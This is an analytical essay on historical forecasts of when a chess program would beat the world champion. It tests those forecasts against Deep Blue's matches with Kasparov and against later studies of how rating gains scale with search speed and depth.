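In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Levy and Newborn published the predictions in their 1991 book, and Phelps and Whitley give several of them. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Thought's chips, said 1994. Larry Kaufman said 1995, Robert Hyatt said 2000, Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said never.

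The mean of the finite answers was 2005, and Whitley put the median at about 2000. The mean excludes the most sceptical respondents, because an answer of "never" can't be averaged. The median can include them, since "never" counts as later than any year. The mean is still about five years later than the median, which suggests that a minority gave very late dates.

Levy's own forecast was 20 years later than the date his line gave. His 1986 title had begun with "when", but his contribution to a book that grew out of the Edmonton meeting was titled *How Will Chess Programs Beat Kasparov?* In it he argued for building more chess knowledge into the programs. Before the 1997 match he again doubted that the machine would win, and he later attributed this to years of hearing people predict faster progress than occurred.

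In the preface to that book, Thompson (1990, in *ComputerChess History*) wrote that the defeat of the world champion was in sight. The book's editors, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, thought it might take "a few years". They also recalled a 1958 prediction that machines would defeat all humans within ten years.

The survey question did not specify whether "defeat" meant one game or a match. Hyatt, who had taken part, understood it as a match. When Whitley put the same question to the newsgroup in 1993, one reader guessed 1996 for a single game and 2020 for a match, and another guessed 1993 and 2003. A third expected no match, reasoning that a champion who had lost a game to a machine would not agree to play one. This ambiguity may explain some of the spread in the Edmonton forecasts.

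### The Deep Thought projection

The Deep Thought team made the boldest use of the speed curve in October 1990. Three of its members had joined IBM, where they were designing a successor. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second and had performed at a rating a little above 2600 since reaching that speed. The successor was to examine more than a billion positions per second. Hsu and colleagues wrote that if the observed relation between speed and strength held, the successor would play at 3400, which was 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record rating.

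A thousandfold increase in speed is almost exactly ten doublings, so the projection assumes 80 points per doubling:

800 ÷ log2(1000) = 800 ÷ 9.97 ≈ 80

Counting in plies gives nearly the same result. The speed-up adds 3.9 plies, or about 770 points at the team's figure of 200 points per ply. The new machine would search 14 or 15 plies in most positions, more than the 12 or 13 that Thompson had thought necessary.

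Assuming 80 points per doubling was reasonable, since that is near the lower end of the range that the self-play experiments produced. Extrapolating so far was risky, because no one had measured the value of a doubling for a program rated anywhere near 3400. A player 500 points stronger than Kasparov would score about 95% against him, but the team's own prediction was more modest. They expected speed alone to make the machine a serious challenger, and a long list of other improvements to make it the winner, "perhaps as soon as 1992".

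The forecast year was when the team expected the machine to play its first game, so it depended on an engineering schedule rather than the rating curve. Hsu was designing a chip that would be more than three times as fast as all of Deep Thought. The team planned to run a thousand of these chips in parallel and expected that to make the machine at least another 300 times faster.

The team had already had a disappointing result with a faster machine. In October 1989 a six-processor version of Deep Thought, searching more than two million positions per second, lost both games of an exhibition match to Kasparov. At 80 points per doubling, it should have been more than 100 points stronger than the usual machine. Two games are too few to show whether it was, and the experimental software had defects. For a game against the former champion Anatoly Karpov in February 1990, the team went back to two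 processors. Deep Thought kept the game even for 50 moves and then blundered in a drawn position. The team believed a stable six-processor version would have been fast enough to avoid the mistake.

### The case that speed would not be enough

Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon, where Deep Thought had also begun, published the opposite forecast in the same year. They concluded that deeper search without more knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess" (quoted by Regan). They added that projections had repeatedly overestimated the actual gain. Murray Campbell co-authored both papers.

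They inferred from the matches between Hitech and Lotech that small increases in search depth cannot make up for an existing gap in knowledge. But the Deep Thought team was planning a larger increase. Lotech had needed about two extra plies to draw level with Hitech in the deeper matches, and the new machine would gain nearly four. The disagreement was about how many plies Kasparov's understanding of chess was worth, which could not be measured by playing two programs against each other.

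The two papers also agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Berliner's forecast applied only if programs' chess knowledge stayed at its then-current level, and the Deep Thought team planned to improve it. They admitted that their evaluation function was probably worse than those of the best commercial chess computers, and they hoped to close the gap soon. The two papers disagreed about whether speed alone could bring a machine to Kasparov's level.

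Checkers, a less complex game than chess, gave the sceptics some support two years later. In August 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, beat the program Chinook by four wins to two in a 40-game match. In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded that the brute-force techniques of the time would not alone defeat human champions in games as complex as checkers.

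Kasparov raised a different objection in a private reply to the Deep Thought team. He granted that a machine searching a billion positions per second might defeat ordinary grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He argued that the very best players would prepare for the particular weaknesses of machines and exploit them. If so, a machine's rating from games against unprepared opponents, or against copies of itself, would overstate how well it would do in a match against him.

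Levy's wins of 1978 and 1984 are good evidence for this. Both came from preparation aimed at programs, and he lost the one time he abandoned it. But the method had stopped working for him by December 1989, when he prepared with the same training partner as in 1984 and lost to Deep Thought 4–0, the score he had predicted. He said the program could see too much even when he had a good position. Perhaps a much stronger player could still make the method work. But Kasparov's record as a forecaster was poor. In January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

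Hyatt, who had said 2000 at Edmonton, moved his forecast back to between 2010 and 2020 in the March 1993 discussion. He had spent two years on what looked like a small problem in evaluation, the isolated passed pawn. Such a pawn can advance without being stopped by enemy pawns, but it has no friendly pawn to defend it. It wins some games, and in others it ties down the pieces that have to protect it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not. Two weeks earlier it had created one of these pawns in a solid position, rated its chances highly, and been lucky to draw. No feasible search was deep enough to follow the game from the pawn's creation, through the regrouping of both armies, to the outcome.

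He saw the same fault in a program that kept a rook on the seventh rank because its rules gave a bonus for that, even though the rook had no pawns to attack there and was needed elsewhere. Hyatt thought that a 14-ply search, if IBM managed it, would be nearly overwhelming in tactics, but that rules this general would still fail against Kasparov if he survived the tactics.

Hyatt's dates make sense only if he thought extra speed had almost stopped helping programs against the best humans. He put Kasparov no more than 200 to 300 points above the top programs. At 80 points per doubling of speed, closing that gap would take three or four doublings, which even slow hardware progress would have supplied within a decade. Hyatt himself said that the searches were already good enough, once the programs' chess knowledge was too.

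### Forty points per doubling

A forecast could assume a much flatter curve and still arrive at an early date. Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, part of an online text on parallel computing, takes Deep Thought as the best machine of 1990 and estimates what could be built within five years. Chips that doubled in speed every year would be about 30 times as fast, and using 1,000 processors would multiply the speed by another 250. Starting from 500,000 positions per second, the two gains together would give 3.75 billion.

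Robinson extrapolated from Thompson's results to estimate a gain of 40 points per doubling of speed above 2500, half of what the Deep Thought team assumed. A factor of 7,500 is 12.9 doublings, which adds about 515 points and gives a rating near 3000. At 80 points per doubling, the rating would have been above 3500. The forecast still reached championship strength despite the smaller gain per doubling, because Robinson assumed a speed-up several times larger than the Deep Thought team did.

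Robinson called the extrapolation naive. Nobody knew how well such a machine would handle the deep positional play of the best humans, or whether communication between the processors could keep pace. The page also includes a warning against the overconfidence that had led computer scientists to lose their bets with Levy.

### Kurzweil's date

In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast a computer chess champion, "which I believe will happen before the end of the century", as quoted in Ross Dawson's *Ray Kurzweil*. Later writers often credit him with predicting the year almost exactly. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gives his predicted year as 1998, but it was published in 1999, after Deep Blue's victory, and does not quote the sentence it relies on, so only "before the end of the century" is well documented.

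Kurzweil later said the method combined the exponential growth of computing power with the number of moves ahead that a champion-level machine would have to look. It adds dates to Thompson's approach.

| Made in | Forecaster | Method | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1980s | Thompson | Speed curve | World class at 12 or 13 plies; no year |
| 1986 | Levy | Trend of ratings over the years | 1994 |
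| 1989 | 43 people at Edmonton | Judgement | Median about 2000 |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | Speed curve and building schedule | Rating of 3400, perhaps in 1992 |
| 1990 | Berliner's team | Matches between two programs | Not in any foreseeable time through depth alone |
| 1990 | Kasparov | Judgement | He and Karpov would beat a billion-position machine |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Hardware trend and required depth | Before the end of the century |
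| Printed 1995, looking ahead from 1990 | Robinson | Speed curve, flatter above 2500 | Rating near 3000 possible within five years |
| 1993 | Hyatt | Judgement, from errors in evaluation | 2010 to 2020 |

### How the slope moves the date

Suppose a machine is G points behind the champion and gains s points per doubling, and hardware takes T years to double in speed. The machine needs G/s doublings to catch up, so the wait is

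years = (G / s) · T

Deep Thought's team put the machine's strength in mid-1990 at about 2600 and Kasparov's record, on the same scale, at about 2900, a gap of 300 points. At 80 points per doubling of speed, closing the gap takes 3.75 doublings. If speed doubles every year, as Robinson assumed for chips, the machine draws level in 1994. Halving the gain per doubling doubles the wait, so at 40 points the machine needs 7.5 doublings and draws level in 1998.

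The next table repeats the calculation for other slopes and for slower hardware. In the last two rows, each doubling adds 10% less than the one before.

| Points per doubling | Doublings needed | Level if speed doubles every year | Level if speed doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1993 | 1996 |
| 80 | 3.75 | 1994 | 1998 |
| 60 | 5 | 1995 | 2000 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 1998 | 2005 |
| 40, then falling | 13.2 | 2003 | 2016 |
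| 30, then falling | No number is enough | Never | Never |

The dates cover almost the same range as the answers that named people gave at Edmonton, which ran from Hsu's 1994 to Cahlander's "never", although every row starts from the same machine and the same champion. In the last row, the gains are 30, 27, 24.3 and so on, and their sum approaches 300 without reaching it.

Errors in the estimated rating gap between the machine and the champion also affect the forecast, especially when each doubling adds fewer points. Deep Thought's rating included only 24 tournament games against grandmasters and International Masters, and the conversion between the American and FIDE scales was uncertain. If the true gap was 400 points rather than 300, the machine needed an extra 1.25 doublings at 80 points each, or an extra 2.5 at 40.

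The Deep Thought team planned to make ten doublings in one step, so this problem affected its forecast less than forecasts that relied on ordinary hardware improving. Ten doublings close a 300-point gap if each adds more than 30 points. At 40 points per doubling, the machine would have reached 3000 instead of 3400, still 100 points above Kasparov. Such an error would have reduced the margin without changing the year. The forecast could still fail if the machine came late, if it searched fewer than a billion positions per second, or if its rating gains did not carry over to games against Kasparov.

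It could also fail if the gains shrank quickly enough. An undated newsgroup discussion involving Uski includes a table of ratings by search speed in which each doubling adds about nine-tenths as much as the one before. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 nodes per second adds 57 points, and going from 1 million to 2 million adds 24. The writer guessed that Deep Blue, at 250 million nodes per second, would search as effectively as an ordinary program at 64 million, which gave it a rating of 2763. The six doublings from 1 million to 64 million add 108 points in this table, whereas a constant 80 points per doubling would have added 480. If the pattern continued, more speed would never raise the program's rating much past 2900.

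## Deep Blue and the historical record as tests of the forecasts

### The machine and its two matches

Deep Blue was the machine that the Deep Thought team had described in 1990, but it arrived late and was slower than planned. The team had hoped it would play its first game in 1992 and examine more than a billion positions per second. Deep Blue first played Kasparov in February 1996, and the version that beat him in May 1997 examined about 200 million per second.

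Hsu (1999) describes the 1997 version of Deep Blue as an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 special chess chips, for a total of 480 chips. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and run its own alpha-beta search at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. With perfect coordination, the chips would have searched about a billion positions per second, but the system sustained a fifth of that. More work on the software could have made it two to four times faster, but the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge.

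In a 12-ply search, one of Deep Blue's 30 processors searched the first four plies, all 30 searched the next four, and the chess chips searched the last four and any captures that followed. Every four plies multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, or 5.6 per ply, close to the figure of six that the team had used in 1990. Deep Blue examined almost 40 billion positions per move. Its basic search reached about 12 plies, and it followed forcing lines to about 40 plies.

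The 1990 plan projected a search depth of 14 or 15 plies. The fivefold shortfall in speed explains only about one of the missing plies. The deeper search of forcing lines presumably explains much of the rest.

Kasparov won the 1996 match in Philadelphia by 4–2. The score was level after four games, and by Hsu's account Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough. For the rematch, the team revised the chip, putting chess knowledge ahead of speed. They also made the weight of each positional feature adjustable from software so they could correct weaknesses during the match, and they changed weights between games. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, with two wins, three draws and one loss.

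### The 1990 projection against the result

Hsu and colleagues had projected a rating of 3400 for a machine a thousand times as fast as Deep Thought. Deep Blue was only 267 times as fast, so a fair test has to use its actual speed:

log2(200,000,000 / 750,000) ≈ 8.06 doublings

At 80 points per doubling, that adds 645 points to Deep Thought's 2600 and gives a rating of about 3245. On the same American scale Kasparov's record was about 2900, so Deep Blue should have been 345 points stronger than him. The logistic formula then predicts a score of 88%, or 5.3 points out of six. Deep Blue scored 3.5, which corresponds to a much smaller advantage:

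400 · log10(3.5 / 2.5) ≈ 58 points

Deep Thought had been 300 points behind Kasparov and Deep Blue finished 58 points ahead, so the total gain was 358 points, or 44 per doubling, a little over half the rate assumed in the projection.

The result depends on how far Deep Thought was behind Kasparov, and the team later revised its estimate. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) put the gap at roughly 350 points when Deep Thought lost to him in 1989. It added that Kasparov had studied all the machine's games beforehand, which could have widened the gap by another 200 points. If the gain per ply held up, closing a 550-point gap would take three more plies, and therefore at least 150 million positions per second.

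This forecast was much closer than the one from 1990. It implies about 71 Elo points per doubling, so at 200 million positions per second Deep Blue should have been about 30 points ahead of Kasparov. The match result corresponds to a 58-point lead. Some of the agreement is luck, since the 200 points for preparation were a guess.

The same overview gives a later starting point. Deep Thought 2, an interim machine that IBM completed in 1991, examined 3 to 5 million positions per second and was about 200 points weaker than Kasparov. The next table shows the gain per doubling from each starting point to the 1997 result.

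| Starting point | Positions per second | Points behind Kasparov | Doublings to Deep Blue | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1990 estimate | 750,000 | 300 | 8.1 | 44 |
| Deep Thought, 1995 estimate | 700,000 | 350 | 8.2 | 50 |
| Deep Thought, 1995 estimate with Kasparov's preparation | 700,000 | 550 | 8.2 | 75 |
| Deep Thought 2 | about 4 million | 200 | 5.6 | 46 |

Three of the four results lie between 44 and 50. The 75 in the third row is based on the assumption that preparation helped Kasparov as much in 1997 as in 1989. That is doubtful, because the team had revised the chip since he last played it and could change its behaviour from one game to the next.

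Deep Thought 2's rating of about 2600 was on the international scale, on which Kasparov was near 2800 and Deep Blue near 2860. The first Deep Thought's 2600 was an American rating. Subtracting it from Deep Blue's 2860 gives a gain of 260 points, or only 32 per doubling, but the two ratings come from different pools of players. Comparing each machine with Kasparov instead avoids this mistake.

Six games also leave a wide margin of error. With two wins, three draws and a loss, the standard error of the scoring rate is about 14 percentage points, or 100 rating points. Over eight doublings, that is about 12 points per doubling, so the 44 in the first row could easily be 20 or 70. A gain of 80 is harder to reconcile with the result, because it would make Deep Blue about 345 points stronger than Kasparov, and a player with that lead would score 3.5 or less in only 2 or 3% of six-game matches.

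Changes to the software, if anything, make the estimate too high. Deep Blue's chips contained far more chess knowledge than Deep Thought's, and the 358 points include the benefit of that knowledge. If it added 100 points, the gain from speed falls to 32 points per doubling. The match is decent evidence that 80 points per doubling was too much to expect against Kasparov, but it isn't enough to establish a better estimate.

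### Move quality, Moravec's chart and the forecast dates

Each game in a match gives only one result but contains dozens of moves that can be analysed. Regan used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse the moves in major matches between humans and computers, leaving out the first eight turns and positions that were already decided. He then converted the errors into a rating, using a statistical model fitted to thousands of games by players rated from 1600 to 2700. The error bars in the next table extend two standard deviations on each side.

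| Match | Deep Blue's score | Deep Blue's rating from its moves | Kasparov's rating from his moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2 out of 6 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| 1997 | 3½ out of 6 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |

By this measure Deep Blue played more accurately than Kasparov in both matches, even the one it lost by two points. Its lead in 1997 was 265 rating points, which is less than the combined error of about 320. Regan warns that the method measures accuracy more than the problems a player sets the opponent, and that accuracy here really means similarity to Rybka 3. Another computer may well resemble Rybka more than Kasparov does. Kasparov's ratings for the two matches are about 200 points below his usual strength, though within the error. He may have played badly, or chosen slightly inferior moves to reach positions he expected the machine to misplay.

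Regan's figures also allow a rough comparison with Deep Thought, whose ratings from seven events in 1988 and 1989 average about 2720, weighted by the number of moves. Deep Blue's 2850 is only 130 points higher, or 16 points per doubling. The error on that difference is about 220 points, so a gain of zero or 40 points per doubling is also possible. Regan also suspects that the method distinguishes poorly between players as ratings approach 3100, so the comparison could understate the gain.

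In *ROBOT* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec charted the rise of computer chess ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is 1,900 points in about 23 doublings, or 82 per doubling, including all gains from better software. Regan describes another of Moravec's charts from the same year, which plots ratings against search depth. The points lie close to a straight line up to Deep Thought 2, which has a rating near 2700 at 11 plies. Deep Blue searches to 13 plies but is rated only 2700 to 2750, well below the line.

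At 200 points per ply, the line would have reached about 3100 at 13 plies, so Deep Blue appears to fall short by at least 350 points. But part of this gap comes from Moravec's ratings of the two machines. Deep Thought 2's designers put it close to 2600, and Deep Blue's result against Kasparov implies about 2860. With those ratings, the two extra plies added 260 points, or 130 per ply. This gain is still well below 200 per ply, but much larger than Moravec's ratings imply.

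Hsu showed a similar chart in his conference slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. He plotted Belle at five depths, Hitech, Deep Thought and a Deep Blue prototype, and marked a "target zone" for the finished machine. He then questioned whether reaching the target depth would be enough. Deep Thought had been a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, because a human who plays the same machine repeatedly learns from its mistakes. If so, part of the shortfall in 1997 comes from comparing a tournament rating with a match result.

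After the rematch, Levy (1997) asked whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. He compared the result with his two extrapolations and concluded only that Deep Blue clearly belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, which is sensible given the one-point margin. Regan places the outcome between the two forecasts of 1990, below the 3400 predicted by Deep Thought's team and above the pessimistic forecast of Berliner's team.

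If the 1997 match counts as the defeat of the world champion, the median forecast at Edmonton was about three years too late. Hsu predicted 1994, which was three years too early, and Levy's fitted line was early by the same amount, according to Whitley. Levy's personal forecast of 2014 was 17 years too late. Hyatt said 2000 at Edmonton, then moved the date to between 2010 and 2020, which was less accurate. Kurzweil's "before the end of the century" was correct, but it covered a ten-year window.

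Ken Thompson's forecast came closest to Deep Blue's actual search. He had expected world-class play at a search depth of 12 or 13 plies, and Deep Blue's basic search reached about 12. Its speed also fell within the 150 million to 800 million positions per second that his forecast implied. The forecast's gain of 50 to 60 Elo points per doubling of speed was not far above the 44 to 50 that most of the calculations from the match give.

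The match did not test Berliner's forecast about deeper search without more knowledge, because Deep Blue had more of both. Hsu's account of the 1996 defeat supports Berliner's view that knowledge mattered. Kasparov's objection that the best players would find and exploit a machine's weaknesses held in 1996 but not in 1997.

### Self-play and other opponents

Most of the self-play experiments gave between 75 and 109 points per doubling. Deep Blue gained about half that per doubling against Kasparov. One likely reason is that a program gains more against a slower copy of itself than against other opponents, an effect already visible in the games between Hitech and Lotech.

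In *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, a contribution to an online discussion, Nerici (2003) gave the same explanation as for those games, that the deeper copy sees everything the other one sees and a little more. The 35-point figure comes from the Swedish rating list, SSDF. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the list's compilers play many different programs against one another on standard hardware. They can estimate the value of speed from how engines on a faster computer score against a range of engines on a slower one.

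An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an extra ply lets a program score 80% against its shallower copy, a difference of 241 points. Both copies misjudge the same kinds of position, so these misjudgements favour neither side and tactics decide the games. Now suppose that the program plays an unrelated opponent of equal strength, and that differences in judgement decide 40% of the games, half of them in each side's favour. If an extra ply raises the program's score to 80% in the other 60% of games and changes nothing in the rest, its total score is

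0.6 · 80% + 0.4 · 50% = 68%

The same extra ply is worth 241 Elo points against a copy and 131 against the other opponent, where the score was 68%.

The lower Swedish figure could have another explanation, however. The programs on the list in 2003 were much stronger and faster than Belle. If the value of a doubling falls as programs improve, the list would show a lower figure than Belle's matches even if the choice of opponent made no difference. Another participant in the discussion made this point, and Nerici agreed that people often suggest it. Separating the two causes would require one program to play both kinds of match at the same speeds.

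Nerici guessed that the gain would be lower still against humans, because engines resemble each other more than they resemble people. An older case suggests the opposite. In the 1970s the program Chess 4.5 played both on its regular computer and on a supercomputer ten times as fast. Hsu and colleagues reported in 1995 that it was more than one full rating class (200 points) stronger on the supercomputer, a gain of more than 60 points per doubling. Chess 4.5 was a strong amateur at best, and their account does not give the number of games, but few comparisons of one program at two speeds on a human rating scale exist.

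Forecasts from self-play can also be too low. Belle's self-play curve flattened at the greatest depths, but Hsu and colleagues found that Deep Thought, and to a lesser degree Hitech, played well above the strength it predicted for their speeds. They suggested that Belle's design had not suited higher speeds, that selective search had improved, and that deep searchers may need different chess knowledge. All three explanations concern the program, which stays the same in self-play but changes from one machine to the next in the historical record.

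### Sixty years of programs on one line

The most complete version of the historical record comes from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. The first author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson of Belle. They collected the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to 31 of them:

R = 1078 + 242 · log10(C)

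Each tenfold increase in computing power, measured in positions per second, goes with a gain of 242 rating points, or 73 per doubling. The standard error of the tenfold figure is 16 points, so its 95% range is roughly 210 to 275. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings. Individual programs' ratings are typically about 180 points above or below the fitted line.

The slope is close to a rule that IBM had used to plan Deep Blue's hardware. The rule, which Thompson and colleagues quote from a 1995 paper by C. J. Tan, is a gain of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. Under that rule, Deep Blue's eight doublings over Deep Thought would have put it about 185 points above Kasparov, with an expected score of 4.5 out of six. It scored 3.5, a difference that chance could explain. IBM's planners presumably drew on the records of some of the same machines,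 so the agreement between 200 and 242 is not fully independent support for either figure.

The fitted line gives a rating of 3087 at Deep Blue's 200 million positions per second. The match implies a rating of 2860, which is 227 points lower. This shortfall is smaller than the one on Moravec's chart and, given the scatter, not unusual for a single program.

The 242 points include the effect of better software as well as faster search, because programs improved over the same 60 years and the newest ones usually ran on the fastest computers. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, the year alone explains 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so in a regression, the estimated effect of computing power also includes most of what better software contributed.

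The size of the distortion is easy to estimate. Suppose each doubling of speed adds s points and better software adds p points per year. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38% per year, which is 0.465 doublings. If both trends were perfectly steady, a regression on computing power alone would find

measured gain per doubling = s + p / 0.465

A year of software progress gets spread over the doublings that happened in the same year. Many different combinations of s and p produce the 73 points that the researchers measured:

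| True gain per doubling of speed | Software progress per year |
|---|---|
| 73 | 0 |
| 60 | 6 |
| 50 | 11 |
| 35 | 18 |
| 0 | 34 |

The straight line and the 88% fit every row equally well. The remaining 12% contains only the improvements that did not rise along with computing power, although Thompson and colleagues describe it as the part due to other factors, such as better algorithms that do not depend on computing power. They partly acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it.

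The first row is certainly wrong, because software did improve. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast. A fiftyfold speedup is 5.6 doublings, so ten years of software improvements outweighed a speed advantage worth about 200 Elo points even at 35 points per doubling. The last row is also wrong, because the self-play experiments show that speed helps when the program stays the same.

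Even with better data, it might not be possible to separate the two cleanly. In Sadikov and Bratko's *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again* (2007), the amount of knowledge in a program affected how deep it could search before the returns began to diminish. A software improvement can therefore change the value of a doubling as well as add points of its own, and the simple sum above omits that change.

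Thompson and colleagues give two other reasons to read the relationship as causal. Engineers in the five fields they studied, which include weather forecasting and oil exploration, run experiments that show more computing power improving results. Thompson and colleagues note that chess after 1997 may be an exception, because computers became cheaper and there may have been less pressure to prove that extra power helped. Organisations have also paid hundreds of millions of dollars for faster systems, presumably because they were convinced that speed helps. Both arguments support the claim that speed matters, but they don't establish whether a tenfold increase is worth 242 points or 120.

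They also ran a stricter test, which removes the shared upward trend by comparing changes in rating with changes in computing power from one observation to the next. The gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 28 per doubling, with a standard error of 55 points per tenfold increase. Changes in computing power explained only 3% of the changes in rating. They point out that the test is demanding because it measures only immediate effects, and programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware.

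The lower figure deserves little weight, however. It comes from 82 observations instead of 31, but the typical error is 1,767 rating points, nearly the whole gap between Moravec's rating of 800 for 1956 and Deep Blue's rating. Successive chess programs differ by far less than that, so the data behind this test probably contain errors or very uneven comparisons.

The ratings in the main regression come from games against humans up to 2006, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play only each other. The self-play results suggest that ratings among engines could be more spread out than ratings against humans. If they are, the later programs make the regression line steeper than it would be on a single scale.

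## The dispute over diminishing returns, 1985 to 2007

A program that searched every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, so the gain from each additional ply must eventually reach zero. Junghanns and Schaeffer started from this limit, where search makes chess knowledge unnecessary, and the opposite one, where perfect knowledge makes search unnecessary. Researchers disagreed about whether the gains had already begun to fall at the depths their programs could reach. Self-play matches of 20 to 80 games were too short to settle the question, so from 1985 researchers also looked for signs of a decline in the moves that programs chose.

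### Why an extra ply helps at all

It is hard to prove that looking further ahead leads to better moves, because a search that stops before the end of the game still depends on a fallible evaluation function and only applies it to later positions. In 1980 Beal built a mathematical model that he hoped would show that minimax makes the scores more reliable. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount in *Search Versus Knowledge* that the scores from the search were instead slightly less trustworthy than a direct evaluation of the position where the search began. Nau confirmed the problem and called it a pathology of game trees.

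A small made-up game tree shows how this can happen. Suppose every position is either won or lost for the player to move, each player always has two moves, and the values of neighbouring positions are independent. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If 61.8% of positions at one level are won for the player to move, the share is the same at every level. Assume also that the evaluation function is wrong about one position in ten.

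A one-ply search in this tree can go wrong in two ways. In a lost position both moves are bad, and the program needs to misjudge only one of them to evaluate the position as won. Lost positions make up 38.2% of all positions and the chance of at least one misjudgement is 19%, so this error occurs in 7.3% of all positions. In a won position the program can misjudge every winning move as losing, which adds 4.4%. The total error rate is 11.7%, worse than the 10% without any search. A second ply raises it to 14.1%.

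Beal showed in 1982 that the pathology can disappear when the values of neighbouring positions are dependent, and so did Bratko and Gams. In real games they are dependent, because a player who is winning usually has several moves that keep the win. Suppose that in the small tree neighbouring positions always have the same value and half of all positions are won. The error rate is then still 10% after one ply, but only 2.8% after two, because the program has to misjudge at least two of the four final positions to get the answer wrong. Nau also found in a simulation that strong dependence can remove the pathology.

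Pearl doubted that chess has enough of this dependence, since one bad move can spoil almost any position. He thought search works because games are full of traps that end them early. Near a trap, the program can calculate the outcome, so its scores are more reliable, and a deeper search reaches more such positions.

Sadikov and colleagues tested both explanations on the endgame of king and rook against king, using a database that gives the exact number of moves to mate for each of the endgame's 28,056 distinct positions. They added random errors to these numbers, ran minimax searches of up to 32 plies from the altered numbers, and compared the resulting scores with the exact numbers. In this endgame, neighbouring positions have related values and White can lose the rook within two moves, and both features were supposed to prevent the pathology. Even so, deeper search generally failed to make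 the scores more accurate, and often made them worse.

Sadikov and colleagues traced the failure to a bias. At the bottom of the tree, White picks the move with the shortest estimated distance to mate. Some estimates are short only by chance, so the program becomes too optimistic, but by a similar amount for all its moves, which hardly affects the choice between them. Once they corrected for the bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth in all but the worst evaluation functions. White also needed fewer moves to mate.

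With the smallest errors in the evaluation function, White played almost perfectly without searching. With larger errors, White's play improved for a number of plies and then levelled off, at a level that depended on how good the evaluation function was. The set-up exaggerates the levelling off, because the program could not recognise mate and even its deepest searches ended in unreliable evaluations. But the result suggests that the gain per ply might shrink well before a search reaches the end of the game because extra depth corrects only some of the evaluation function's mistakes.

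### Counting changed moves

In 1985 Newborn proposed a way to measure the value of deeper search without playing any games. A program searches positions from real games to depth 1, then 2, then 3, up to a fixed limit, and records its preferred move at each depth. For each depth, the experimenter calculates the share of positions in which the preferred move differs from the one at the previous depth. Later researchers called such tests go-deep experiments.

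Newborn assumed that a new choice at a greater depth is usually a better one. If so, the gain from an extra ply should be proportional to how often that ply changes the move:

RI(d + 1) = RI(d) · BC(d + 1) / BC(d)

Here RI(d + 1) is the rating improvement from searching d + 1 plies instead of d, and BC(d) is the share of positions in which the preferred move changes at ply d. If one ply changes the preferred move in 30% of positions and adds 200 points, and the next changes it in 27%, the formula predicts that the second ply will add 180 points.

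Newborn tracked Belle's choices in 447 positions to a depth of 11 plies. According to Heinz, the results matched Thompson's self-play curve closely. This agreement supported the formula only weakly, because the curve came from short matches with one program.

The best-known go-deep experiment followed in 1997, when Robert Hyatt and Newborn had Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From ply 9 to ply 14, each extra ply changed the program's choice of move in about 15 to 17% of positions, although the two had expected that rate to keep falling. By Newborn's formula, the fourteenth ply should then have added about as many rating points as the ninth.

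Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with the program DarkThought and got a similar result. The two programs still found a new best move in an average of 16% of searches from 11 to 14 plies. DarkThought's rate dropped to 13.7% at ply 14, which could have been the start of a decline, but it was still about 15% when Heinz later extended the searches to 16 plies.

These samples were too small to distinguish a constant rate from a slow fall. With about 345 positions and a rate of 16%, the standard error is 2 percentage points. A rate that started at 17% and fell by a twentieth of its value with each ply would be 13.2% after five plies, less than two standard errors from the 16% average. Heinz also found duplicates among the 347 positions and removed them, leaving 343. In *Experimental Results* (Heinz, 1999), the rates calculated from Hyatt and Newborn's own result file differ from those they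 published.

### What a changed move proves

A program can change its move without choosing a better one. Heinz asked readers to imagine a program that keeps switching between a few good moves. It would change moves often at every depth without getting stronger. Real programs do this to some extent. Many prefer one move at odd depths and another at even depths, because the side that makes the last move in the search tends to look better.

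Heinz therefore also counted "fresh" moves, which the program had not chosen at any earlier depth. Suppose a program chooses move A after two and three plies, B after four, A again after five and C after six. Its choice changes three times, at plies 4, 5 and 6, but only B and C are fresh. In the DarkThought and Crafty searches, 30 to 50% of the changes were fresh whatever the depth. Heinz took this as support for Newborn's hypothesis, since the programs kept finding new best moves as they searched deeper.

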